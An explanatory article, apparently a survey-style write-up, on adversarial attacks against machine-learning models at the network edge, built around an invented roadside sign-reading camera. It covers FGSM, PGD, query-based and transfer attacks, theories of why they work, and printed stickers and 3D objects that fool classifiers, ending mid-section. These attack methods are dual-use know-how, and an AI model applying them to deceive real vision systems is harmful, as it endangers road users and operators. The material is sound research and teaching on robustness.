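# Adversarial attacks on machine learning at the network edge, and defences against them

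## What edge machine learning is and how its inputs can be attacked

Edge machine learning means running trained models on or near the devices that collect the data, such as cameras, vehicles, drones, phones and radio equipment, or on the gateways that connect those devices to a wider network. The models turn signals from their surroundings into decisions, often within a fraction of a second. Anyone who controls part of those surroundings therefore controls part of a model's input, and can sometimes manipulate it to cause a wrong decision. An input deliberately altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the idea to work from 1988 and, for spam filters, 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective method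 of attacking neural networks.

### Why decisions move to the edge

*Internet of Things (IoT) Edge Challenges and Functions* (Hong, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes edge computing as an arrangement that puts substantial computing and storage close to mobile devices, sensors, actuators and machines, where "close" can refer to physical distance, network layout or delay. The document, RFC 9556, is an informational publication of the Internet Research Task Force and does not set a standard. In it, "edge device" means equipment between the data source and the cloud, such as a gateway, although the source itself may also compute. Research on machine learning usually uses the term more broadly, which suits this subject better. Here, an edge device is any computer at or near the place where data arises, including a data source such as a camera. The back end is the larger remote computers to which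 an edge device may send data.

Delay is one reason to make decisions locally. Some applications need an answer within a few tens of milliseconds, and industrial motion control can run on cycles of microseconds, which may be too short for a signal to reach a distant data centre and return, even at the speed of light. The ordinary Internet also gives no guarantee about how much delays will vary. Bandwidth is another reason, since a laser cutter can produce over a terabyte of data an hour. Although 5G and Wi-Fi 6 can in theory carry 4.5 terabytes an hour, a permanent link of that capacity costs more than most applications can justify. Vehicles, drones and oil rigs also lose their connections. Sending raw data elsewhere can expose private information. Hong and colleagues point out that an observer can infer employment, family status and income from a household's smart-meter readings.

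### A roadside camera, step by step

Suppose a camera on a pole beside some roadworks recognises the temporary speed signs and passing vehicles. It alerts a traffic centre and approaching cars when a lorry stops in a closed lane or a sign does not match the limit in force. This example is invented, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) reports measurements of a very similar system called Edge-TSR. It reads traffic signs from a car's dashboard and runs on a 399-dollar Nvidia board that draws between 7 and 25 watts.

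A webcam supplies 30 frames a second. On every third frame, a neural network detects regions that may contain a sign. Software crops each region with a margin around it and scales it to a fixed size, and a second network assigns it to one of 41 classes of sign, with a confidence score. A decision rule then uses the last five labels for the same sign. It locks a label that appears at least three times with a high enough average confidence, and after that only strong evidence for another label can displace it. During a live drive, with nothing sent to the cloud, detection and tracking took about 66 milliseconds and each classified sign another 35, so a frame with one sign took about a tenth of a second.

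An outsider can reach this chain at every step, though not with equal ease.

| Step | What happens there | How an outsider can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Light from the road becomes an image | By changing the scene (a sticker, a poster, a parked object) or by shining light into the lens |
| Preprocessing | Software selects frames, crops and rescales | Through the image; with access to the device's software, by altering the code |
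| Model | The networks find objects and assign labels | Through the image; with access to storage or memory, by copying or altering the model |
| Decision | Rules combine labels over several frames | By keeping the misleading object in view for long enough; with access to the software, by changing thresholds |
| Message or actuator | The camera sends an alert, or a barrier moves | By forging, replaying or blocking traffic on the network link |

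*Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) orders attacks by the access they need. They range from using the device's ordinary channels (its sensors, interface and network connection), through measuring its power draw and probing its circuit board, to opening the chip itself. Opening the chip requires a specialised laboratory and often destroys the device. Changing what is in front of a camera requires only access through its sensor, which must stay open for the camera to work.

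### Evasion attacks and other causes of a wrong answer

An evasion attack uses adversarial examples against a deployed model without changing the model. In one of NIST's examples, researchers misled a classifier under a range of physical conditions by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Similar stickers on the roadworks sign would be an evasion attack on the camera, because they would change the network's input but not the network.

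The traffic centre could receive the same false alert for different reasons. A poisoning attack tampers with a model's training. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of intrusion detectors in industrial plants, which operators often retrain on data from the running plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can get the detector to treat those signals as normal, so that a real attack later goes unnoticed.

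A backdoor is a poisoning attack that has no effect until a trigger appears in the input. BadNets, the first published case (2017), added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the trained classifier then gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch. At the roadside, a sticker that triggers a backdoor could look just like one that works by evasion. But the backdoor sticker works only if someone has already tampered with the training data or code, whereas an evasion sticker can fool a cleanly trained model.

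Hardware faults can make a network misclassify without any change to its input. Isakov and colleagues describe an experiment, DeepLaser, in which researchers removed a chip's packaging and shone a laser on the chip. The laser flipped bits in the network's last layer, and the network misclassified.

Edge systems also make mistakes without any attacker. Edge-TSR correctly labelled 75% of sign appearances on busy city streets at night, 69% in rain, and 62% on country roads without street lights. Vassilev and colleagues reasonably leave such errors out of their taxonomy, but frequent errors make attacks harder for the camera's operator to notice. If a system misses or misreads nearly a third of sign appearances in rain, one more misread sign gives the operator little reason to suspect a sticker.

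### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

The NIST taxonomy separates predictive systems, which classify or estimate, from generative ones. It sorts attacks on predictive systems, such as the camera's, by stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

An attack can aim to break availability, integrity or privacy. An availability attack denies others timely and reliable service, for instance with inputs that make the computation slow and resource-intensive. An integrity attack, such as evasion, makes the system produce wrong outputs. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. Sources differ on where some attacks belong. Isakov and colleagues treat an attack that stops a smart camera from classifying recordings, so that no alarm sounds, as denial of service, but under NIST's definitions it is an integrity violation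 if the attacker uses a misleading input. *A Comprehensive Survey of AI Security Threats in IoT and Edge Cloud* (Cherappa, Cho and colleagues, 2026) puts model theft in a separate class, while NIST classifies it as a privacy attack.

A targeted evasion attack is meant to produce one particular wrong output, such as making the camera report a limit of 80 where the sign shows 50. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, which is enough for someone who only wants to keep the camera from reading the sign.

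NIST lists six attacker capabilities: control over the training data, control (or lack of control) over its labels, control over the model's parameters, control over the source code, control over the inputs to the finished model, and the ability to send queries and receive answers. A person at the roadside controls only the inputs, and only indirectly, since they can change the scene but cannot set the value of each pixel. Any change they make has to keep working as distance, angle and light vary and as the camera adds its own distortions. *TinyML Security* (2024), a survey of machine learning on very small devices, concludes that adversarial examples are often very difficult to carry out in physical surroundings, though they could be devastating in a vehicle or a hospital.

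Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its parameters and, under NIST's definition, also its training data, its design and any defences. A black-box attacker can at most see the model's outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between, and may know the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker who can see outputs can search by trial and error for an input that fools the model, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who can't see outputs can prepare the input on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real one, and rely on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another.

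Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only a system's normal interfaces. That fits an online service better than a roadside camera, where each query means changing something beside a live road and the camera's output may never become public. However, the same camera may be on sale. Isakov and colleagues mention an attack on a neural network's design that assumes the attacker buys the same device and measures it in private. The buyer can test inputs on that copy as often as they like and may be able to extract the model, which makes adversarial examples much easier to find. White-box results therefore deserve more weight for devices that anyone can buy, even though they look like a laboratory's worst case.

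### Measuring an attack

Two measures are common in this field. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker wants.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate do not always add up to 100%, because success rates are calculated in different ways. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 sign images correctly when nobody interferes. An attack then alters every image, after which the model still classifies 300 of those 900 correctly and the remaining 100 incorrectly, so its robust accuracy is 30%. If any wrong label counts as a success, the success rate is 70% over all the images, but that includes the 100 the model got wrong before the attack. Over the 900 it had classified correctly, the rate is 67%. If the attacker needs the label "limit 80" and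 gets it for 200 images, the rate is 20% over all the images. Published success rates follow all of these conventions, so comparing two of them requires checking how each was calculated.

Robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the stated attack, since a weak attack leaves it high. Vassilev and colleagues note that defences have a history of doing well against weak attackers and then failing against stronger ones. They want defences tested with adaptive attacks, whose designers know the defence in full.

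An attack's success rate can also differ between single images and video. Under Edge-TSR's rule, a wrong label needs at least three of the last five observations. If each observation went wrong in the same way with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of a wrong label would be 10*p*³(1−*p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1−*p*) + *p*⁵. An attack that works on 30% of frames would then produce the wrong label in 16% of five-observation windows, and one that works on 80% of frames would do so in 94%. Real frames are not independent, because a sticker stays on the sign from one frame to the next. A camera that passes or watches the sign also collects many windows. Mishra and colleagues designed the rule to handle blur and flicker, not attacks. Voting may well reduce the effect of a weak attack, but it can also lock in the wrong label if the attack succeeds briefly.

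### What is different at the edge

Much of the above would also apply to a model in a data centre. The main differences at the edge are the attacker's position and the defender's options.

An attacker may have physical access to the scene a device senses or to the device itself. In *Trustworthy Edge AI*, Sen and Dasgupta (2026) describe altered traffic signs, spoofed environmental readings and manipulated industrial signals as attacks at the source of the data, separate from tampering with the device. Full physical protection of equipment in the field is close to impossible, according to *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026).

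Edge devices have limited computing resources, as Edge-TSR shows. Mishra and colleagues set 15 frames a second as the minimum for real time, which allows 66.7 milliseconds per frame. On the live drive, their system ran at 16.18 frames a second, or 61.8 milliseconds per frame, which leaves about five milliseconds to check whether an input looks suspicious. They did not tune their software for the hardware, so a manufacturer might be able to free up more time. But their board has far more computing power than a basic production chip for the job, with a peak of 67 trillion operations a second against 5 trillion for the Mobileye EyeQ6 Lite.

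This may be part of why the literature seems to contain so few defences for such devices. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers addressed them. The search required terms such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML", so it would miss general defences that could also run on a small device, and the adversarial attacks it found mostly concern phone apps. The review is decent evidence that few people have built defences against evasion specifically for the edge, but it does not show that such defences cannot work there.

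Edge systems also run without human supervision. Hong and colleagues describe gateways that run continuously and unattended and recover from faults without help. Edge-TSR made 10,371 recognition decisions in 55 minutes, about three a second, which is too many for an operator to review individually. The barrier has moved or the warning has reached the cars before anyone checks the decision.

The last difference is scale. Hong and colleagues mention a standard mechanism for installing the same software on a potentially large number of edge nodes at once. If a thousand cameras run the same model, an input that fools one has a good chance of fooling the rest. Sen and Dasgupta instead stress the great variety of edge hardware and software, which they treat as a burden because it makes patching harder. Both descriptions can be true, since devices differ between manufacturers but are alike within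 a product line. For evasion, the similarity matters more, and some variety might even help the defender.

Established security practice covers only part of this. The security section of RFC 9556 deals with authentication and trust between devices, denial of service, and leaks of personal or proprietary data. It contains nothing on manipulated model inputs, which is understandable in a document about networks. The same document does, however, describe running trained models on IoT devices and lists self-driving cars as a use. NIST's taxonomy has the opposite gap, because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity. The roadworks camera needs both kinds of protection, because with conventional security alone it could prove its identity, encrypt its link and still send a timely alert about a speed limit that nobody had set.

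## How a small change to an input changes a model's decision

The second network in the roadworks camera receives a cropped picture of a sign and returns one of 41 labels. Its input is a list of thousands of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and an attacker may be able to shift many of them slightly at once. The easiest way to see why slight shifts can matter is to look at a model that only multiplies and adds.

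### The arithmetic of a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, *s* = **w**·**x**, where **x** is the list of inputs and **w** the list of weights. The sign of the score decides the class, so a positive score might mean "limit 50" and a negative one "some other sign". Some early spam filters worked this way, and in the mid-2000s researchers got spam past them by slightly editing the messages (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey*).

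Suppose an image has 1,000 values between 0 and 1, every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and the image scores +0.4. The attacker may change each value by at most 0.03, which is just under 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon). The attacker lowers by 0.03 each value with a positive weight and raises by 0.03 each value with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0006, but all 1,000 together lower it by 0.6, from +0.4 to −0.2, so the model gives the other answer.

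Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each change is randomly up or down, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.0006 × √1,000, or about 0.02. To flip this decision, random noise would have to move the score 21 times as far as it typically does. A model can therefore pass every test with random noise and still be easy to attack. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) explains mathematically how this can happen.

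The gap between the effects of chosen and random changes widens with the number of inputs, *n*. When the weights are all the same size, the chosen shift is √*n* times the typical random one, whatever that size and ε are. This ratio is about 32 for 1,000 inputs, 55 for a 32 × 32 pixel colour image (3,072 values) and 388 for a 224 × 224 pixel one (150,528 values).

The attacker doesn't need to get every sign right. If a share *q* of the signs is correct, the score moves by 0.6 × (2*q* − 1), which exceeds 0.4 once *q* passes five sixths. With a budget of 0.06, *q* only has to pass two thirds. An attacker with only a rough idea of the weights can therefore succeed, which matters later for attacks on models that the attacker can't inspect.

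### Gradient attacks on neural networks

A neural network stacks many weighted sums and puts a simple non-linear function after each layer, so no single list of weights describes it. But for any particular image, someone who has the parameters can calculate how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. This list of rates is the gradient, and for small changes to the image it acts like the weights in a single weighted sum. Training uses the same kind of calculation, called backpropagation, to adjust the parameters, while an attacker uses it to adjust the image and keeps the parameters fixed.

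In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google found pixel changes, invisible to people, that made a network classify a yellow school bus as an ostrich, as Communications of the ACM recounts. Their search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

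Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label, and ∇ₓ L is its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. The attacker runs the image through the network to calculate the loss, then uses a backward pass to calculate the gradient. Only the sign of the gradient at each pixel is used. The attacker brightens the pixel by ε if the sign is positive and darkens it by ε if the sign is negative. For a targeted attack, the attacker calculates the loss for the label they want and moves each pixel in the direction that lowers it.

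On a linear model, this is the same choice of signs as in the worked example. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The budget was large, at 0.25, but the digits stay legible because they are almost pure black and white. With the same budget, a deeper network misread 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On photographs the changes could be much smaller. In one demonstration, a change equal to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record altered the label that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gave to a photograph.

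A single step relies on the gradient at the original image, which becomes less accurate as the image moves away. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took many small steps instead and recalculated the gradient each time. Their method is projected gradient descent (PGD):

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than the budget ε, and the projection Π moves any pixel that has gone outside the budget back to its edge. For example, if a pixel had brightness 100 in the original image and the budget is 8, it can range from 92 to 108. If the pixel is at 107, the step size is 2 and the gradient's sign is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. All the other pixels move in the same step, and the attacker then calculates a new gradient from the new image. Mądry and colleagues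 began each run at a random point within the budget, because different starting points can lead to different results.

They compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 brightness steps. Their network, trained on attacked images (a defence covered in a later section), classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. FGSM reduced that to 56.1%, and 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 45.8%. A claim that a device is robust can therefore mislead if it rests on FGSM alone, which would have overstated this network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

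Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images, and the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much worse errors, though they conceded that isolated ones might exist. An attack with a different loss function left 46.8% accuracy, which fits the conjecture. Current evaluations more often use AutoAttack, a set of several strong attacks, but even that gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a stronger, undiscovered attack may exist.

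### Attacks without gradients

A black-box attacker can't calculate a gradient directly but can often measure one by querying the model. With the linear model, they could raise one input slightly, see how far the score moved, and work out that input's weight. One query for the original image and one for each of the 1,000 inputs would reveal the whole model. A larger image would take many more queries, so many attacks change a pattern of pixels at once and use the change in score to guess a good direction in which to change the image. Tekeste and colleagues describe one early method, ZOO, which estimates gradients from the confidence values that an online service returns.

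Other attacks use random search and never estimate a gradient. The attacker tracks the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They try random changes and keep each one only if it shrinks the margin. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) formally defines the attack as successful when the margin falls below zero, and as failed if the query budget runs out first.

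Some systems return a label without a score, so the attacker sees no sign of progress until the label changes and has to work along the boundary between two labels. The Boundary Attack, also in Tekeste and colleagues' survey, starts with a change large enough to produce a wrong label and gradually shrinks it while keeping the label wrong.

An attacker who sees only a model's labels, and not its scores, needs many more queries. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the strongest score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) puts the upper end for label-only attacks at tens of thousands of very similar queries, which a defender who monitors queries might notice.

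No one monitors a camera that the attacker has bought. If the attacker can feed images straight to its classifier, 10,000 queries take about six minutes at Edge-TSR's speed of 35 milliseconds per query.

The other black-box route uses a surrogate model and needs few queries to the target, or none. The attacker runs FGSM or PGD on the surrogate, whose parameters they know, and submits the result to the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) avoided the need for a large labelled training set by generating artificial inputs, asking the target to label them and training the surrogate on the answers. The surrogate need not be the same kind of model as the target. In a companion study, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), deep networks and a simple linear method both worked as surrogates for every type of model examined except decision trees.

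### Why an attack on one model works on another

The surrogate route depends on transferability, and the linear example gives a first reason for it. A surrogate's weights only need to have the same sign as most of the target's weights, and two models trained for the same task on similar data will probably share many signs. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this explanation in 2014. In their tests, when a deep network and a linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Examples designed to fool one member of an ensemble of twelve networks gave the whole ensemble an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for examples designed to fool all twelve.

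Transfer is less reliable against better-protected targets. Seven steps of PGD on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network left it with 50.0% accuracy when the attacker used the network's own gradients. With gradients from a separately trained copy, accuracy was 64.2%. Gradients from a version with ordinary training left 86.0%, barely below the 87.3% with no attack at all. The choice of surrogate makes a great difference, and attackers can choose too. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), researchers ran attacks from 4 surrogates against 8 targets on 2,000 photographs, and surrogates trained to resist attacks turned out to produce the examples that transferred best. A defender who publishes a hardened model may therefore be handing attackers a better tool for use on everyone else's models. (They used a budget of 16 brightness steps, twice Mądry's, which makes transfer easier.)

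*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) covers more than a hundred methods for improving transfer, sorted into six families. One family attacks several surrogates at once, so that the result depends less on the peculiarities of any single model. Average success rates can still mislead, though. Katzir and Elovici found in 2021 that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example will fool an unseen model, and *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites their study as evidence that claims about transfer are often overstated. This uncertainty is a real obstacle for an attacker with one sticker and one chance, but a smaller one for an attacker who can try many stickers or who has the manufacturer's full-size model as a surrogate for the compressed one on the device.

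### Explanation one: networks are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks have these weaknesses because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which make them easy to train. As a result, many tiny changes to an input add up, just as they do in the linear score. The common suspicion in 2014 was instead that deep networks were extremely non-linear and had overfitted, that is, learned the accidents of their training data.

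Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence was the success of a single gradient step, since a one-step method should work badly on a sharply curved function. They also increased ε gradually along the attack direction and found wrong answers over long, continuous stretches, where the older view would have predicted isolated pockets. They also tested a radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear model that responds only near patterns it has learned. It misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, against 97.6% for the deeper network. However, such models generalise poorly, and the deep versions they tried were hard to train.

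Later evidence contradicts the strict form of the linear explanation. Many modern networks are made of linear pieces joined at sharp bends, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a way to find every bend along a straight line between two inputs. Under the linear explanation, an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece, but they did not, and there were significantly more bends in the attack direction than in random directions. PGD's advantage over FGSM is further evidence, because the extra steps would gain nothing on a truly linear function. However, that comparison came from a network trained to resist attack, and Mądry and colleagues noted that with small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to come close to PGD.

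Many small, coordinated changes to an input still add up, even in a nonlinear model. But this doesn't explain why training produces a model whose output depends so heavily on faint patterns.

### Explanation two: useful patterns that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the faint patterns are real information. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number. For a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and −1, a feature is useful if *y*·*f*(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to indicate the right class. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst change that the budget allows. A dog's floppy ear is robust, while a faint texture that often appears with dogs may be useful but easy for an attacker to reverse. Ordinary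 training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns both kinds of feature.

In the main experiment, the researchers took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a new label at random, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label. They then stored the image under the new label. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the collection looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and the 10% expected from guessing. Because the visible content no longer matched the labels, the network must have learned mostly from the small alterations, and the patterns it learned also held in normal photographs.

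In this version, the visible, robust features can still correlate slightly with the new labels, and Gabriel Goh showed that this leak accounts for a small amount of the accuracy. In a second version, all images of one class received the same wrong label, so the robust features consistently pointed to the wrong answer and could only lower accuracy. The network still scored 43.7%. On a simplified set of larger photographs, networks trained on the two versions scored 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

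In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain only the features that a robust network used. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way was considerably robust, so the vulnerability comes at least partly from the data.

This account explains transferability, because different models trained on similar data should find the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. The designs that learned most from the mislabelled images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

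Non-robust features can't be the whole explanation, as the researchers who proposed them acknowledged. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and that teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) concludes that a network can't learn good general representations from non-robust features alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features may be small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. The relabelling result still needs explaining on any of these views, which makes it the strongest single piece of evidence in this debate.

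### Explanation three: high-dimensional geometry

On this view, adversarial examples would exist even with perfect training data, because in spaces with thousands of dimensions, correctly classified inputs lie close to misclassified ones. On an ordinary globe, 5% of the surface lies within 0.05 radii of the plane through the equator, but on a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, more than 99% does. Because of this effect, called concentration of measure, if a classifier is wrong on any 1% of such a sphere, about 99% of all points lie within a tenth of a radius of a mistake, although two random points are typically 1.4 radii apart.

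In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a bound of this kind for an artificial task, separating points on two concentric spheres. For every possible model, the bound links the error rate to the average distance from a point to the nearest mistake. The networks they trained came close to the bound. On this task, the only way to push mistakes further away is to make fewer of them. Later proofs extend the idea to other data. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) restates one result, that the chance of a point having an adversarial example nearby approaches 100% as the number of values in each input grows.

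The proof applies only if the data are not concentrated in a tiny part of the space, but real images are. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural CIFAR-10 images of one class vary in only about 20 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. People also recognise the altered images easily, so a more robust classifier is possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that concentration of measure is probably not enough by itself to explain adversarial examples in practice, and suggests that a robust classifier may exist but be hard to find with current training methods.

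However, the crowding of real images supports a different geometric argument. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) pointed out that if the data lie on a thin surface in a space with many dimensions, a great many directions lead off it. The network is trained only on the surface, so its answers just beside it can be almost anything.

For each class, Salvatore and colleagues took many samples of random noise and adjusted each one until a network assigned it to that class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting inputs spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. If the inputs confidently labelled "cat" extend across nearly every dimension, then every picture of a dog is close to one of them. In a simplified model, the squared distance from a random point to the class falls from about 500 to about 50 as the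 class's dimension rises from near zero to the maximum. In theory, networks with smaller class regions should also be more robust, and this held across 18 networks.

This is probably the best current version of the geometric account, but the evidence has gaps. Every search began from random noise, which is spread over all dimensions, so some of the 3,060 must come from that starting point. A second estimate, which counts the directions in which the class region extends, gives at least 500. That is still far above 20, so the conclusion holds even if 3,060 is too high. The result for the 18 networks is a correlation, and training against attacks could both shrink the regions and raise robustness without either causing the other.

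### Current views

Networks appear to represent more features than they have internal dimensions, which forces the features to overlap. This overlap is called superposition, and the newest hypothesis, proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), is that it causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that the same feature can be robust or brittle depending on which others it overlaps with. If it overlaps with a feature that decides the label, a small change to one disturbs the other. The hypothesis is still young, but it would connect the older accounts, because linearity lets an attacker find the sensitive direction and overlap determines which directions are sensitive.

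Recent overviews present several explanations without choosing among them. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists geometry, non-robust features and linearity, along with several measures of how strongly a network amplifies small changes. Tekeste and colleagues report that some researchers believe robustness will require models to learn causal relationships that stay the same across environments, while others are pursuing it by different means. The explanations are largely compatible. Linearity describes how small changes add up, the feature account describes what some of them exploit, and geometry describes why so many of them are possible.

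The two explanations differ on one practical point, whether a fleet of cameras would be safer if it ran several different models. If an attack exploits a blind spot in one set of weights, a second model will usually be immune. If it exploits a pattern in the training data, every model that learned from similar pictures of road signs may share the weakness. The results on transfer suggest something in between. Taking gradients from a separately trained copy of Mądry and colleagues' network, instead of from the network itself, reduced the attack's effect on accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the network still lost more than a quarter of its correct answers.

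## Printed patterns and text placed in front of cameras

FGSM and PGD set the value of every pixel, which an attacker beside the roadworks can't do. The attacker has to print a pattern and put it in front of the camera, and the pattern changes between the printer and the classifier.

### Why a printed perturbation usually fails

The attack on the linear model with 1,000 inputs worked because each small change had the opposite sign to the weight that multiplied it. If the camera turns slightly and the picture shifts by one pixel, each change is multiplied by the next weight along instead. If neighbouring weights had unrelated signs, only about half of the changes would still lower the score, and the attack would do no more than random noise. Neighbouring weights in real networks are more related, but a change of angle or distance can still misalign the changes with the weights.

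From further away, the sign also covers fewer pixels, so each pixel averages several printed dots and a fine pattern of slightly lighter and darker dots blurs away. Even close up, a camera may not pick up very small changes, as Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They add that digital attacks usually alter the whole image, including the background, which a roadside attacker can't do.

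Printing and lighting can introduce errors larger than the adversarial perturbation. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) found significant colour errors even in the best commercial colour 3D printing. It allowed for an error of up to 0.15 in each colour channel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 38 of 255 brightness steps, and for lighting that halves or doubles the brightness. Mądry and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10 changed each value by at most 8 steps. An error that shifts the whole print equally preserves the pattern, but it moves the image far from the one the attacker used to calculate the gradient.

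Some simple perturbations do survive being printed and photographed. In 2016 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed images altered with FGSM, photographed them with a phone and found that a classifier still misclassified them. However, the phone faced the page almost squarely, and software used printed markers to straighten and crop each photograph. A year later another group argued that such patterns posed little threat to self-driving cars because they failed under realistic changes of view. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts this dispute and the contrary results that soon followed.

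### Optimising over many views

The method that changed the picture was expectation over transformation, from Athalye and colleagues. The attacker stops looking for a pattern that fools the model in one image and looks for one that fools it on average over many simulated views. In the form they used for their experiments, the attacker chooses the altered input x′ that maximises

E_T[ log P(y\* | t(x′)) ] − λ · E_T[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

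Here x is the original and y\* is the label the attacker wants. Each t is a transformation, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or added camera noise, and T is the distribution of transformations the attacker expects. E_T is the average over transformations drawn from T, and P is the probability that the model assigns to y\*. The second term keeps the change small by penalising the distance *d* between the altered and original objects as they would appear in the camera image. This distance is measured in a colour space that roughly matches human perception, and λ sets how much it counts.

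Averaging the logarithm favours patterns that work in every view. Suppose one pattern gives the wanted label a probability of 0.99 in one view and 0.01 in two others, while a second pattern gives it 0.6 in all three. The average logarithm is about −3.1 for the first and −0.5 for the second, so the attacker chooses the second.

The search resembles PGD. At each step the attacker samples new transformations, calculates the gradient through them, and changes the pattern in the direction that helps the attack on average. The method extends to solid objects, because rendering an object as an image is also a transformation. For a fixed pose and light, each pixel of a simple rendering is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface plus a constant, so the attacker can calculate how the colour at each point affects the model's output.

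Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception-v3, a standard image classifier. They altered 1,000 photographs, then applied 1,000 random changes of scale, angle, brightness, noise and position to each. On average, the network assigned the attacker's label to 96.4% of the resulting images and the correct label to 0.9%. With 200 simulated 3D objects seen from random angles, the average success rate was 83.4%, but it varied widely between objects.

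They also printed two objects in 3D and photographed each 100 times while moving around it. The network labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as something else wrong in 16, and correctly in 2. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59, as something else wrong in 31, and correctly in 10. It had classified unaltered prints correctly every time.

A pattern that must survive a wider range of transformations generally needs a larger and more visible change. The method is also not guaranteed to work for views outside the range the attacker chose. However, it defeats defences that randomly rotate or rescale the input before classification, because the attacker can include those random changes in T.

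### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues used a similar average over views to attack real road signs. They took some of the views from photographs, because simulated views can miss physical effects. They also confined the changes to the sign's surface, shaped them like graffiti that passers-by would ignore, and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

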